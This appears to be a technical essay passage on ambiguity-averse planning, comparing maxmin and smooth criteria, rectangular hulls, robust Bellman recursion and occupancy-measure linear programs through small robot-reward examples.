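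Aryal and Stauber (2014), in *A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players*, work through a game that makes it easy to see where the extra pessimism comes from. Player 1 chooses L, R or O. Player 2 is nearly sure that player 1 will choose R but allows for a probability of up to ε that player 1 does something else. If player 1 chooses O, player 2 loses 1 and the game ends. Otherwise player 2 chooses M or N without knowing whether player 1 chose L or R. M pays 101 after R and 0 after L, while N pays 100 after R and 101 after L.

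Before the game, the worst case puts all of ε on O, and player 2 plans to choose M. If his turn comes, O is no longer possible, and the worst case puts ε on L instead. When ε is above 1/102, he then abandons his plan and chooses M with probability only 1/102. The hull allows a probability of ε for O and, if O does not happen, another ε for L. With ε = 0.05, this raises the maximum probability that player 1 does something other than R from 5% to 9.75%. Using the hull, player 2 plans from the start to choose M with probability 1/102, and he follows that plan when his turn comes.

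### Why the hull depends on the order of the news

Suppose the agent first hears whether the ball is red, instead of whether it is green. Its next-step beliefs are the same under every prior, because the chance of red is always 1/3. If the ball is not red, the chance of blue is between 1/4 and 3/4. Pasting these beliefs together gives back the original set, so that set is already rectangular. The agent values blue-or-green at 2/3 and never changes its mind.

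So two agents can agree about the urn, face the same bets and learn the colour at the same moment, yet one values blue-or-green at 2/3 and the other at 4/9. They differ only in which message they expect along the way, and neither has received it yet. Epstein and Schneider also note that the hull that suits the message about green is not rectangular for the message about red.

Bastianello and colleagues give a starker example, which compares a bet on red with a bet on blue or green. The probabilities of winning are known to be 1/3 and 2/3. When b ranges from 0 to 2/3, an agent that uses the hull and expects to hear whether the ball is green values the first bet at 1/9 and the second at 0, so it prefers the bet that is half as likely to win. They accept this reversal and say that it reflects the ambiguity that the message will create.

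The dependence on messages also creates a problem when several agents share beliefs. Aryal and Stauber add a third player, whose information during the game differs from player 2's. They require players 2 and 3 to hold the same beliefs about player 1, and each player to treat the others' choices as independent. If player 3 is unsure what player 2 will do, a set of beliefs that makes player 2 consistent is then not rectangular for player 3, and for some payoffs player 3 will abandon his plans. Making every player consistent in every such game therefore requires letting players 2 and 3 disagree about player 1.

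### The robust Bellman recursion

In a Markov decision process, the messages are the states that the agent reaches. An agent that is consistent in Epstein and Schneider's sense can work backwards from later states to earlier ones, as in ordinary dynamic programming. The ordinary method is the Bellman recursion, in which the value of a state is the reward of the best action there plus the discounted value of the states that follow. The robust version adds a worst case at every state:

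v(s) = max over π of min over r in R_s of Σ_a π(a) · [ r(a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) ]

Here π is a probability distribution over the actions at state s. Each hypothesis assigns a reward to every action at s, and R_s is the set of these lists of rewards. The agent starts with any guess for v, substitutes it into the right side of the equation to get a better guess, and repeats.

The method comes from work on uncertain transition probabilities. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, address the problem that the best policy can be very sensitive to these probabilities, which people can rarely estimate accurately. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, proves that all the main results of dynamic programming carry over to the worst case if the uncertainty is rectangular. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness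 in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, report that their robust algorithm has the same worst-case complexity as the original recursion.

The garden, where the set is rectangular, illustrates the recursion. On the lawn, any chance of mowing lowers the worst case below the 2 that trimming earns, so the robot trims. If the recursion starts with a value of 0 everywhere, the value of the lawn rises to 2, then 2.5, 2.875 and 3.03, and approaches 3.2, the return guaranteed by always trimming.

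The recursion also converges when the set is coupled. Grand-Clément shows for uncertain transitions that the robust recursion has a unique fixed point, one set of values that it leaves unchanged, whether or not the uncertainty is rectangular. Gadot and colleagues state the same for rewards. Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, so a programmer who runs the recursion on a coupled set sees it converge and gets no sign that anything is wrong.

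But on a coupled set, the recursion solves a different problem, because it converges to the value for the set's rectangular hull, as Gadot and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1. At state s, the recursion uses only R_s, the lists of rewards possible at that state. The hull combines one hypothesis's list at one state with another hypothesis's list at the next, but it never adds a new list at any single state. R_s is therefore the same for the coupled set and its hull, so the recursion performs the same calculation on both and reaches the same fixed point. Because the hull is rectangular, that fixed point is the hull's correct worst-case value.

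An agent that plans this way enlarges its set of reward functions, though no one decided that it should. Even two hypotheses that differ at 20 states produce a hull of more than a million combinations, only two of which the designer proposed. The recursion stays fast because it never lists the combinations.

If an agent will replan at every state and cannot commit, Epstein and Schneider's theorem gives it a reason to use the hull that is unrelated to computing time. Gadot and colleagues overlook this argument from economics when they write that only computational concerns motivate rectangularity and that it lacks a practical justification. How strong the reason is depends on what the agent does once it has the larger set.

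### The coin and the corridor under the hull

In the coin example, the two hypotheses reward acting boldly in opposite rooms. Their hull contains these two reward functions and two more, one that gives acting boldly a reward of 1 in both rooms and one that gives it 0 in both. The last one determines the worst case. Backward recursion gives 0 for acting boldly and 0.4 for playing safe in either room, so each room is worth 0.4 and so is the start. The robot plans to play safe, does so, and gets 0.4 under both original hypotheses. Its old plan would have gotten 0.5 under both.

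Pasting gives the same result in terms of beliefs. Pasting a belief in hypothesis 2 onto room A and a belief in hypothesis 1 onto room B produces a belief in which the coin is still fair, but hypothesis 2 is true if the coin sends the robot to A and hypothesis 1 is true if it sends the robot to B. Nobody believes that what the designer wanted depends on a coin flip that happened after her preferences were fixed, but this belief determines what the robot does.

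The consistent robot and the replanning robot act identically in both rooms and earn the same 0.4. The consistent robot's only advantage is that it correctly predicts this in advance, so it accepts the offer of 0.45 to skip the toss, while the replanner turns it down. Without such an offer, it gains nothing from consistency.

The consistent robot will also give up reward to avoid information. If it could switch off its camera before the coin lands, it would act without knowing which room it is in. Acting boldly would then earn 0.5 in expectation under either hypothesis, and there would be nothing to paste together, because the robot would face only one situation. With the camera on, it expects 0.4, so it would give up any amount of reward below 0.1 to keep the camera off. An agent that maximises expected reward never gives up reward to avoid free information.

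Consistency does protect the robot in the corridor, where it visits both rooms. With the hull, acting boldly is again worth 0 in each room, so the robot plays safe twice and earns 0.8 under either hypothesis. Its old plan would have guaranteed 1, but a robot that starts on that plan, forgets what it has earned and replans in room B could end up with 0.4. If an agent cannot remember or commit, the hull keeps it from carrying out only part of a plan that must be completed to be worthwhile.

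### Adding experts with a veto

Bastianello and colleagues justify the hull without starting from backward calculation. They treat each prior as the opinion of an expert who advises a government. If all the experts think one policy is better than another, the government chooses it. If they disagree, the government follows the precautionary principle by applying maxmin to their opinions. Bastianello and colleagues then ask which experts to add so that the government never regrets its choice after receiving a message.

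The larger group must include the original experts, who keep their vetoes. It must agree with the original group about the probability of each message, and respect any judgement on which the original experts would be unanimous after a message. Adding as many experts as these conditions allow provably gives exactly the hull. Listening to a single expert would also avoid inconsistency, but the larger group is preferred because there seems to be no objective way to choose the best expert.

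This is probably the best case for the hull as something a group might choose deliberately. Its weakness is that the conditions preserve agreement after each message but not before it. The coin example has two original experts, one for each hypothesis. Before the toss, both value acting boldly in both rooms at 0.5 and playing safe at 0.4, but in each room they disagree. The conditions therefore admit a new expert who thinks the reward depends on the coin, and this expert vetoes the bold plan. The robot then plays safe, even though both experts the designer consulted advised against it.

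Their own example with the two undisputed bets has the same structure, since every original expert ranks blue-or-green above red. They defend the reversal by pointing to the ambiguity that the message creates. This defense is somewhat convincing for the urn, where hearing "not green" leaves the agent unsure about odds it used to know, but less so for the robot, which learns nothing about the reward from seeing the room.

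### What the enlarged set is supposed to mean

Epstein and Schneider find the original preference for blue-or-green intuitive and present its reversal as a drawback of consistency. They do not claim that the hull is always right. They conclude from the urn example that ambiguity can make dynamic consistency "problematic" in some settings, even though a maxmin agent can always achieve it.

They find it appealing without qualification in other settings, where people naturally describe their uncertainty one step at a time. In one of their examples, a quantity rises or falls by 1 at each step, and the agent knows only that the chance of a rise is within some range, such as 0.4 to 0.6. The chance at one step does not restrict the chance at the next, so the set is already rectangular and pasting adds nothing. The range can also vary in width, for example by widening after a surprising step.

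The larger set is appropriate for some reward problems. Suppose rooms A and B belong to different owners whose wishes are unrelated. Then acting boldly could be wrong in both rooms, and the designer should have included that possibility from the beginning. But in the coin example, she knows that acting boldly is right in exactly one room, and taking the hull discards this knowledge.

Epstein and Schneider answer the objection that nobody believes the pasted distributions by distinguishing the set of models an agent thinks possible from the set of priors that represents its preferences. The agent need not believe every prior in the second set, because that set also reflects how it reasons, including that it works backwards. Epstein and Ji interpret the enlarged set in the same way. On this view, the robot doesn't think the coin affects the reward, but it acts as if it did because it takes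 a separate worst case in each room and knows in advance that it will.

The distinction answers the objection that the robot holds an absurd belief, but the robot still gets 0.4 instead of 0.5. The distinction also weakens the usual reason for planning for the worst case, which is that the worst case might be true. If the worst case comes from the agent's method of reasoning, the designer accepts a loss to guard against something she knows cannot happen.

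Epstein and Schneider's reply concerns a kind of set that economists use in robust control, in which the agent considers every model within a fixed overall distance of a reference model. Such sets are not rectangular, so the hull is larger. Epstein and Schneider say they know of no intuitive choice that the hull contradicts in this case, though they admit they cannot prove there is none.

For rewards, a similar set does produce such a choice. Suppose the designer's best guess is that acting boldly earns 0.5 in either room, and she is sure only that the Euclidean norm of her two errors is at most 0.12. Playing safe earns 0.4 as before. Acting boldly in both rooms has a worst expected return of 0.5 − 0.12/√2, or about 0.415, because the limit applies to the two errors jointly. The hull allows an error of 0.12 in each room, so the worst expected return from acting boldly falls to 0.38 and the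 robot plays safe.

The gap widens as the number of rooms grows. With 100 equally likely rooms and the same overall limit, acting boldly everywhere guarantees 0.488. The guarantee computed with the hull is still 0.38, because the hull allows a combined error ten times the designer's limit.

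## What consistency requires of smooth ambiguity aversion

The hull makes a maxmin agent consistent by adding reward functions to its set. A smooth agent instead gives every hypothesis a weight, and its caution comes from the concave function φ. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005) proposed this criterion in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, partly because, unlike maxmin, it separates what the agent believes, described by the weights, from how much it dislikes ambiguity, described by φ.

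Their criterion judges a plan once. Expressed as a certainty equivalent, the plan's score is:

value at the start = φ⁻¹( Σ p_i φ(R(π, r_i)) )

### Applying the criterion one step at a time

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2009), in *Recursive smooth ambiguity preferences*, build a version for decisions that unfold over time. Suppose the agent will hear message E or message F, and is unsure of the probability α of E. It first applies the smooth criterion to what remains in each branch, which gives two certainty equivalents, v_E and v_F. Then it applies the criterion again to the next step alone:

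value today = φ⁻¹( average over α of φ( α·v_E + (1 − α)·v_F ) )

At each step the agent therefore averages φ of an expected value, and this average covers only the ambiguity about what happens next. The values v_E and v_F already account for all later ambiguity. Such an agent is consequentialist and dynamically consistent by construction, because a better plan in one branch always raises today's value.

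With reward uncertainty, the agent knows the odds of the next state but not the reward it is collecting. The same construction then gives a Bellman recursion with a smooth average where the robust recursion has a minimum:

v(s) = max over π of φ⁻¹( Σ_i p_i φ( Σ_a π(a) · [ r_i(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) ] ) )

The value v(s′) is the same number under every hypothesis, so if a hypothesis gives low reward in the current state and high reward from s′ onward, the high reward does not offset the low one.

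In the coin example with the square root for φ, acting boldly has a certainty equivalent of 0.25 in each room, so the recursion, which averages the two, values the bold plan at 0.25. The start-of-task criterion values it at 0.5 because it combines the rewards from the two rooms under each hypothesis before applying φ. A robot that uses the recursion and must choose a single action in each room plans to play safe and expects 0.4.

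So far this resembles the hull. But while a maxmin agent that works backwards is still a maxmin agent, with a larger set, a smooth agent that works backwards may not be a smooth agent in the original sense. Savochkin and colleagues point out that its initial ranking of plans may not match any smooth criterion applied at the start of the task, whatever the weights.

The recursion also makes the amount of caution depend on the length of a step. With φ(x) = −exp(−2x) and no discounting, acting boldly for one step, for a reward of 1 or 0, has a certainty equivalent of 0.28. If the same visit is divided into ten steps, each with a tenth of the reward, the recursion values each step at 0.0475 and the visit at 0.475, so the robot now prefers acting boldly to a safe 0.4. The total return under each hypothesis is unchanged, but the recursion treats the ten steps as separate unknowns that can offset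 each other, when in fact the robot is wrong in all ten or in none.

Hansen and Miao (2022) encounter this problem in *Asset pricing under smooth ambiguity in continuous time* when they shrink the time step towards zero. They divide the ambiguity-aversion parameter by the length of the step, citing earlier work in which the ambiguity adjustment vanishes without this scaling. In the ten-step room, this scaling replaces the 2 with 20, which brings the value back to 0.28. A designer who uses the recursion therefore has to choose φ for a particular step length.

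### When the start-of-task criterion is already consistent

Savochkin and colleagues determine when an agent that judges plans once, with the smooth criterion, never has a reason to depart from them. The agent knows it will receive one of two messages, and they assume that φ is increasing, strictly concave and three times differentiable.

Some agents are consistent because no ambiguity remains after the message, but this doesn't help a robot that never observes a reward. Others are consistent because they apply φ separately inside each branch and then average the scores using fixed odds for the message. In the coin example, the robot knows the odds of the message, but it averages over the coin before it applies φ. If it applied φ inside each room, it would value the bold plan at 0.25 from the start and never adopt it.

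For everyone else, φ must be exponential:

φ(x) = −exp(−θx), with θ > 0

up to a change of scale and an added constant. The agent's beliefs must also satisfy a condition, which is easiest to understand from the algebra. A plan's expected return is α times what it yields in branch E plus (1 − α) times what it yields in branch F. Under exponential φ, a return of x in branch E therefore enters the score as exp(−θαx). The probability of the branch multiplies θ, so an agent that reaches a branch it thought half as likely should be half as averse to ambiguity there.

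If the agent is unsure about α, the right amount of aversion inside the branch is uncertain too, and more aversion can favour a different option. Savochkin and colleagues' condition requires the ranking of options inside each branch to be the same for essentially every α the agent considers possible.

They give an example where this holds. Branch E has probability 1/3 or 2/3, with equal weight on each, and contains two outcomes. If E has probability 1/3, the chance of the first outcome within E is equally likely to be 1/3 or 2/3. If E has probability 2/3, the agent must believe that this chance is 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3, with weights 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The second set of beliefs is less spread out, by exactly the amount needed to cancel the doubled aversion. I doubt anyone would arrive at such beliefs except by solving for them.

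A rectangular set of priors lets the odds of the message, the beliefs after E and the beliefs after F vary independently. In *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, a revision of their earlier paper, Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2024) find that the agent's evaluations of the two branches combine independently in the same way in the exponential case.

Under reward uncertainty, the robot knows the transition probabilities, so α has only one possible value and the condition reduces to statistical independence between the unknown rewards in the two branches. In the coin example, that means four equally likely hypotheses instead of two, including one under which acting boldly earns 0 in both rooms. These are the four reward functions of the hull, now with weights attached. With θ = 2, the robot values the bold plan at 0.38, so it plans to play safe for 0.4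 and follows that plan.

Even with independent rewards, the robot has to adjust θ to stay consistent. If the safe reward is lowered to 0.3, the bold plan is better at the start. A robot that keeps θ = 2 after entering a room values the bold action at 0.28 and switches to the safe one. If it halves θ because it had a one-half chance of reaching that room, it values the bold action at 0.38 and keeps to the plan.

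Common choices of φ other than the exponential do produce inconsistent preferences. Savochkin and colleagues give an example using Ellsberg's urn, with φ(x) = ln(1 + x), bets that pay 100, and a chance of blue spread evenly between 0 and 2/3. At the start, blue-or-green scores 4.21 and red-or-green 4.17. After "not green", the scores are 3.69 and 3.98, so the preference reverses. These scores use Bayes' rule within each hypothesis but leave the weights on the hypotheses unchanged. Updating the weights as well gives 3.84 and 3.89, and the preference still reverses.

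Power functions do not ensure consistency either. *Time-consistency of optimal investment under smooth ambiguity* (2021) concerns an investor who does not know the average growth rate of a risky asset and whose attitudes to risk and ambiguity are both described by power functions. Her best plan at the start is inconsistent, and from some point onwards she regrets having committed to it. Under the best consistent strategy, she takes on more risk as time passes.

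### Why the square root is excluded

Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2026), in *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, reach a similar restriction without assuming the smooth criterion. They study agents with recursive preferences, who can value a plan by working backwards with the same rule at each step. They also assume monotonicity, meaning that if one plan gives at least as much discounted utility as another however the uncertainty turns out, the agent must like it at least as much.

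A recursion with the square root violates even the seemingly weak requirement of monotonicity. Compare two plans for the corridor, again without discounting. One earns 1 for certain in room A, and then 1 or 0 in room B, depending on the hypothesis. The other earns nothing in A, and then 2 or 1 in B. Both have a total return of 2 under one hypothesis and 1 under the other. Under the recursion, the first plan has value 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 and the second has value 1.46, because the square root is flatter between 1 and 2 than between 0 and 1. Adding 0.1 to the certain reward in A makes the first plan better under both hypotheses, but its value rises only to 1.35, so the robot still chooses the second.

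To plan consistently, an agent must value a sure reward the same whether it adds the reward before or after adjusting for ambiguity. Marinacci and colleagues prove that a monotone recursive agent must have this property, which they call translation invariance. It means that adding a constant to every outcome raises the certainty equivalent by that constant. The agent then has constant absolute ambiguity aversion, so adding the same sure amount to an ambiguous plan and a sure one does not change its choice between them.

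Among smooth criteria, only a linear or an exponential φ has this property. The square root, the logarithm and other powers do not, since they make an agent less cautious as its sure wealth grows. This is often a reason to choose them, because a designer may want a robot that takes more chances once it has secured a good return. But Marinacci and colleagues say that combining this behavior with recursion requires weakening monotonicity.

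By their theorem, a plan's value at the start must also equal the value found by applying the start-of-task criterion to the rest of the plan after each possible event, then combining those values with the one-step rule. They call this generalised rectangularity because it extends Epstein and Schneider's condition to agents that are not maxmin. For an agent that maximises expected reward, it is the ordinary law of iterated expectations. The theorem still holds if the agent learns, but there is then a separate equation for every history.

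If the agent also prefers to hedge, its preferences must be variational. It takes the lowest expected utility over all probability distributions, after adding a penalty that is larger for less plausible distributions. Maxmin is the special case in which every penalty is either zero or infinite.

### Replacing the running totals with a reweighted posterior

Exponential φ also helps a robot with a coupled set. In the corridor, a robot can keep to its plan by remembering what it would have earned under each hypothesis. With exponential φ, it can store the same information as a change to its weights.

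Let c_i be the reward the robot has already earned under hypothesis i, and x_i the expected return still to come. Without discounting, the start-of-task score is

Σ p_i φ(c_i + x_i) = −Σ p_i · exp(−θc_i) · exp(−θx_i)

The past enters only as a factor exp(−θc_i) on each weight. Define new weights

q_i = p_i · exp(−θc_i) / Σ_j p_j · exp(−θc_j)

The score is then a positive constant times Σ q_i φ(x_i). The robot can forget its earnings and plan the rest of the task as if it were starting now with the weights q. After each step it multiplies the weight of every hypothesis by exp(−θ × reward just earned under that hypothesis) and rescales the weights to sum to 1.

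Take θ = 2 and even odds. After acting boldly in A, the robot has earned 1 under hypothesis 1 and 0 under hypothesis 2, so it multiplies the weight of hypothesis 1 by exp(−2), or about 0.135. In room B, the certainty equivalents are:

| Weights on hypotheses 1 and 2 | Bold in B | Safe in B |
|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Reweighted: 0.12 and 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.40 |

A robot that replans with the original weights switches to the safe action. With the new weights, it acts boldly as planned, and randomising would not improve on that.

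This update has the same form as Bayes' rule, with exp(−θ × reward) in place of the likelihood, but the robot has seen no evidence. Its degree of belief in hypothesis 1 is still one half, so a designer who read the weight of 0.12 as a belief would be misled. A robot that has to report its beliefs, or use them for anything else, should store the original posterior separately.

Hansen and Miao also interpret exponential caution as a change of weights, but their weights depend on future returns. The exponential average equals a minimum over altered weights, with a penalty for moving away from the original ones. The minimising weights are proportional to p_i · exp(−θx_i), so they shift towards hypotheses under which the agent expects to do badly from now on. Applying this to the reweighted posterior gives weights proportional to p_i · exp(−θ(c_i + x_i)), which depend on the total return. If the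 world is deterministic and the robot does not randomise, the total under each hypothesis stays the same throughout the plan, and so do these worst-case weights. In the corridor they are one half each in both rooms, whereas the replanner that uses the original weights has different worst-case weights in each room.

With discounting, a reward at step t counts for γ^t at the start, so the factor for each hypothesis becomes exp(−θγ^t × reward). When the robot measures future returns in the units of the current step, it must also replace θ with θγ^t. With γ = 0.9 and θ = 2, it should use about 0.24 after 20 steps, which makes it close to an agent that maximises expected reward. If it kept θ at 2, it would become more cautious than its first plan required and could abandon the plan for that reason alone.

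### Why reweighting does not repair the coin example

In the coin example, the robot enters room A having earned nothing, so both factors are exp(0) = 1 and the weights stay at one half each. Acting boldly is then worth 0.28 and playing safe 0.4, so the robot drops its plan, just as it would without the reweighting.

To keep to the plan, the robot would have to reweight the hypotheses by what it would have earned in room B. Room B contributes 0 under hypothesis 1 and 0.5 under hypothesis 2, so the factors are 1 and exp(−1) ≈ 0.37, and the weights become 0.73 and 0.27. The robot would also have to halve θ, because it had a one-half chance of reaching room A. Acting boldly would then be worth 0.62, and the robot would keep to the plan. But like the robot that carries a note about room B, it would no longer be consequentialist.

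## Keeping the original set and holding to the first plan

The hull and the recalibrated φ both change the agent's criterion so that replanning agrees with the first plan. A more direct response is for the designer to keep the original hypotheses and criterion, solve the coupled problem once from the start, and have the agent carry out the resulting plan.

The main argument for keeping the original set and holding to the first plan is that no other procedure has a better worst case, judged from the start. Every procedure for choosing actions is a policy, including replanning at every step and playing safe as planning with the hull requires, and the first plan has the highest worst-case return of all policies. It guarantees 0.5 in the coin example, where both alternatives guarantee 0.4, and it also does better in the corridor.

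In Grand-Clément's terms, one policy strictly Pareto dominates another if it has a higher return under every model, here every hypothesis. No policy strictly dominates the first plan, because the first plan maximizes the lowest return and a policy that dominated it would have a higher one. In the coin example, however, the first plan strictly dominates what the replanner does.

The argument only helps an agent that can commit, and Epstein and Schneider wrote about agents that cannot fully commit. Software can commit more easily than most people, because a deployed policy is usually a table or a trained network that maps states to actions, and running it involves no new judgement about the worst case. The designer still has to compute the first plan, and the robust Bellman recursion cannot compute it, because it solves the problem for the hull instead of the original set.

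### A linear program for the first plan

The planner can avoid the rectangular hull by optimizing over occupancy measures instead of computing a value for each state. Grand-Clément attributes the need for rectangularity to the value function, which has one entry per state and so requires a separate worst case in each. An occupancy measure describes the whole plan, and the return under every hypothesis is linear in it.

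Write μ(s) for the probability that the agent starts in state s. A list of nonnegative numbers d(s,a) is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when it satisfies one flow constraint for each state:

Σ_a d(s,a) = μ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s|s′,a′) d(s′,a′)

The left side is the discounted number of visits to s. The right side adds the visits at the start to those that come one step after a visit elsewhere. The two equations for L and S in the garden are flow constraints.

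The maxmin problem then becomes:

maximise z, choosing z and d(s,a) ≥ 0
subject to z ≤ Σ d(s,a) r_i(s,a) for every hypothesis i,
and the flow constraint for every state

The program maximizes the guarantee z, which cannot exceed the lowest of the returns, so at the solution z equals the worst case. The objective and constraints are all linear, so standard software can solve this linear program in polynomial time. Each hypothesis adds one constraint, so two hypotheses that differ at 20 states add two, although their hull has more than a million members.

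Dividing each d(s,a) by the total for its state then gives the policy, as before. In the garden, the flow constraints fix the total for the lawn at 1.6. If m is the occupancy of mowing and t is the occupancy of trimming, the program maximises z subject to z ≤ 5m + 2t, z ≤ 2t and m + t = 1.6. The solution is t = 1.6 and z = 3.2, so the robot always trims.

In the coin example, the flow constraints give each room a total of ½, again without discounting. Let x be the occupancy of acting boldly in A and y that of acting boldly in B. The safe action takes up the remaining 1 − x − y, so the program is:

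maximise z
subject to z ≤ 0.4 + 0.6x − 0.4y and z ≤ 0.4 − 0.4x + 0.6y,
with x and y between 0 and ½

Adding the two constraints gives 2z ≤ 0.8 + 0.2(x + y), which is at most 1. So z cannot exceed 0.5, and it reaches 0.5 only when x and y are both 0.5. Dividing these by the room totals gives probability 1 for acting boldly in each room.

### Why the agent needs no memory to carry it out

The program searches only over occupancy measures, so its answer is always a stationary policy. Gadot and colleagues show in their Lemma 2 that when the set of reward functions is convex and compact, some stationary policy achieves the best worst-case return, even compared with policies that remember what has happened.

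The lemma follows from the fact that every policy shares its occupancy measure with some stationary policy. The written proof also claims that the two policies match at every time step, which is false in general. In a world with one state, for example, no stationary policy can mow at every even step and trim at every odd one. The lemma still holds because only the discounted totals matter. With γ = ½, a stationary policy that mows with probability two thirds at each step has the same totals as the alternating policy. The argument does not use convexity, but it needs known transition probabilities and unobserved rewards. Without these, a policy with memory can sometimes do better.

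By the lemma, the robot needs only a table with two entries to carry out the plan. It would need the running totals from the corridor only if it worked out the plan again in room B.

### The fixed weights behind the first plan

Lemma 3 of Gadot and colleagues explains where the inconsistency comes from. For a convex set of reward functions, the maximum and the minimum can change places:

max over π of min over r of R(π, r) = min over r of max over π of R(π, r)

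On the left, the agent commits to a policy and an opponent then picks the worst reward function. On the right, the opponent picks first and the agent responds. Moving second normally helps. In the coin example, if the opponent has to choose hypothesis 1 or 2 first, the robot acts boldly only in the room where that helps, and it gets 0.7.

Convexity removes the advantage because the opponent can then choose a mixture, a reward function Σ w_i r_i with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Adding the mixtures to the set doesn't lower the agent's worst-case return, since a weighted average of returns is never below the lowest of them. The mixtures also differ from the hull. In the coin example, a mixture gives acting boldly a reward of w in room A and 1 − w in room B, which always add up to 1, while the hull's worst member gives it 0 in both rooms.

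The proof uses the occupancy measure again. The return is linear in d and linear in r, and both sets are convex and compact, so by the classical minimax theorem the order of optimisation makes no difference.

The opponent's best choice is the least favourable mixture, the weights for which even the best policy earns least. In the coin example, with weight w on hypothesis 1, the best policy earns

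½ max(w, 0.4) + ½ max(1 − w, 0.4)

This equals 0.5 for every w from 0.4 to 0.6 and is higher outside that range. Every weight in the range is therefore least favourable, and acting boldly in both rooms is a best policy under each of them.

The first plan is optimal for the least favourable mixture. It earns at least the guarantee z under each hypothesis, so it earns at least z under any mixture of them. By Lemma 3, the most any policy can earn under the least favourable mixture is z. That mixture is a single known reward function, and a plan that is optimal for a known reward function stays optimal in every state it reaches.

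An agent that fixed these weights at the start would thus never gain by leaving its plan. The replanner leaves because it computes new weights in each room:

| Where the robot solves the problem | Least favourable weight on hypothesis 1 | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Before the coin lands | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.5 |
| In room A | 0 to 0.4 | 0.4 |
| In room B | 0.6 to 1 | 0.4 |

If the robot uses a weight of 0.5 from the start, then in room A it values acting boldly at 0.5 and playing safe at 0.4, so it acts boldly. The same weight works in the corridor, where the robot in room B again compares 0.5 with 0.4. It doesn't need to keep running totals or a note about the other room.

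These weights are not beliefs, because maxmin does not use the designer's probabilities. If she were 90% sure of hypothesis 1, the range would still be 0.4 to 0.6. The weights also depend on the whole task, including rooms the robot may never enter. In that sense the robot still violates consequentialism, though its planner uses only an ordinary reward function. The designer does not have to compute the weights separately, because a solver returns them with the plan as the multipliers on the return constraints.

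A smooth agent has such weights too. If π is its first plan, the weight on hypothesis i is proportional to p_i φ′(R(π, r_i)), where φ′ is the slope of φ. A small move from π towards another policy changes the score in proportion to the weighted sum of the changes in return. Because π is the best plan, no such move can raise the score, so no policy has a higher return than π under the weighted reward.

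### Ties and randomised plans

Fixed weights do not always identify the plan. In the single room with two bold actions, each right under one hypothesis, the first plan tosses a coin between them. The only least favourable weight is ½, which gives both actions an expected reward of 0.5. An agent that stores only the weight may break the tie by always taking the same action, and its worst-case expected reward is then 0.

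Plotting each policy as a point, with its returns under the two hypotheses as coordinates, shows when this happens. Grand-Clément proves that when the transition probabilities are known, these points fill a polygon (or a polytope, with more hypotheses) whose corners all belong to deterministic stationary policies. The first plan is the point whose smaller coordinate is largest, and a least favourable weighting gives the slope of a line that touches the polygon there. In the coin example the first plan is the corner (0.5, 0.5), where lines with many slopes touch the polygon. In the single room it is the middle of the edge from (1, 0) to (0, 1), where only one line touches the polygon, and that line touches the whole edge.

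Whenever the first plan needs to randomise, the weights make the actions it mixes equally good. In the garden with the square root for φ, the robot mows a third of the time and has returns of 4.8 and 2.13. The formula for smooth agents gives weights of 0.4 and 0.6, so mowing is worth 0.4 × 5 = 2, the same as trimming. Because the weights don't determine how often to mow, the robot also has to store the probability of one third.

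With N hypotheses, some optimal plan randomises in at most N − 1 states. This follows from counting the constraints at a corner of the linear program's feasible region, where there is always an optimal solution. With two hypotheses, the agent therefore has to remember at most one probability.

Ties can also arise when the plan is deterministic. A simplex solver returns a corner of the range of weights, which in the coin example is 0.4 or 0.6. At 0.4, the two actions in room A tie. A designer can avoid this by choosing a weight inside the range. More generally, she can store the plan with the weights and let the agent depart from the plan only for a strictly better action.

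### Rewards within a fixed distance of a best guess

A designer may have no short list of hypotheses, only a best guess r₀ and a limit on how wrong it is as a whole. This is the coupled set that Gadot and colleagues study, with distance from r₀ measured by an L_p norm and a radius of α. For such a set, the worst-case return of a policy has a closed form:

worst-case return = R(π, r₀) − α ‖d‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

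This follows because the return is linear in the reward. If the true reward function is r₀ plus an error e, the return is R(π, r₀) plus the sum of d(s,a) · e(s,a). When the p-norm of e is at most α, the lowest value of that sum is −α ‖d‖_q, by Hölder's inequality. With the Euclidean norm, where p and q are both 2, the worst error points in the opposite direction to d, so each reward falls by α d(s,a)/‖d‖₂. The opponent therefore lowers rewards most for the actions the agent takes most often.

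Suppose the best guess in the garden is that mowing and trimming both earn 2 and recharging earns 0, and α is 1. A robot that always trims has an occupancy of 1.6 for trimming and 0.4 for recharging. The Euclidean norm is 1.65, so its guarantee is 3.2 − 1.65 = 1.55. If it randomises evenly between mowing and trimming, the occupancies are 0.8 for each and 0.4 for recharging, the norm is 1.2 and the guarantee rises to 2. Randomising helps because the opponent can't concentrate on a single action. The worst-case reward function for this plan gives mowing and trimming the same reward, 1.33, so it doesn't determine how often to do each, and here too the robot has to store its probabilities.

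The norm determines which reward errors the agent guards against. With p = 1, the opponent puts the whole error on the most frequent state-action pair. With p = ∞, it can lower every reward by α, and the penalty is α/(1 − γ) for every policy because occupancies add up to 1/(1 − γ). The agent then behaves as if r₀ were correct. A weighted norm suits a designer who trusts some rewards more than others.

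Unlike an ordinary sum of rewards, the penalty ‖d‖_q does not split into one term per state. If the agent changes its action in one state, it changes the penalty for all the others, so value iteration cannot find the best policy. Gadot and colleagues use a policy-gradient method instead, which improves a policy in small steps. Each round has four parts:

1. Compute the occupancy measure of the current policy, by applying the flow constraints repeatedly until the numbers settle.
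2. Compute the worst-case reward function for that occupancy measure from the formula.
3. Evaluate the current policy under that reward function, as if it were the true one.
4. Shift probability towards the actions with higher values, and adjust the result so that the probabilities in each state add up to 1.

The method computes a new worst case in every round, but this is harmless because each one applies to the whole plan from the start. For p strictly between 1 and ∞, the gap to the best guarantee after k rounds is provably at most proportional to 1/k, the same rate as for a known reward function. However, the number of rounds needed grows faster with the size of the problem. With S states, A actions and the Euclidean norm, it scales with (SA)^2.5 · A, compared with SA for a known reward.

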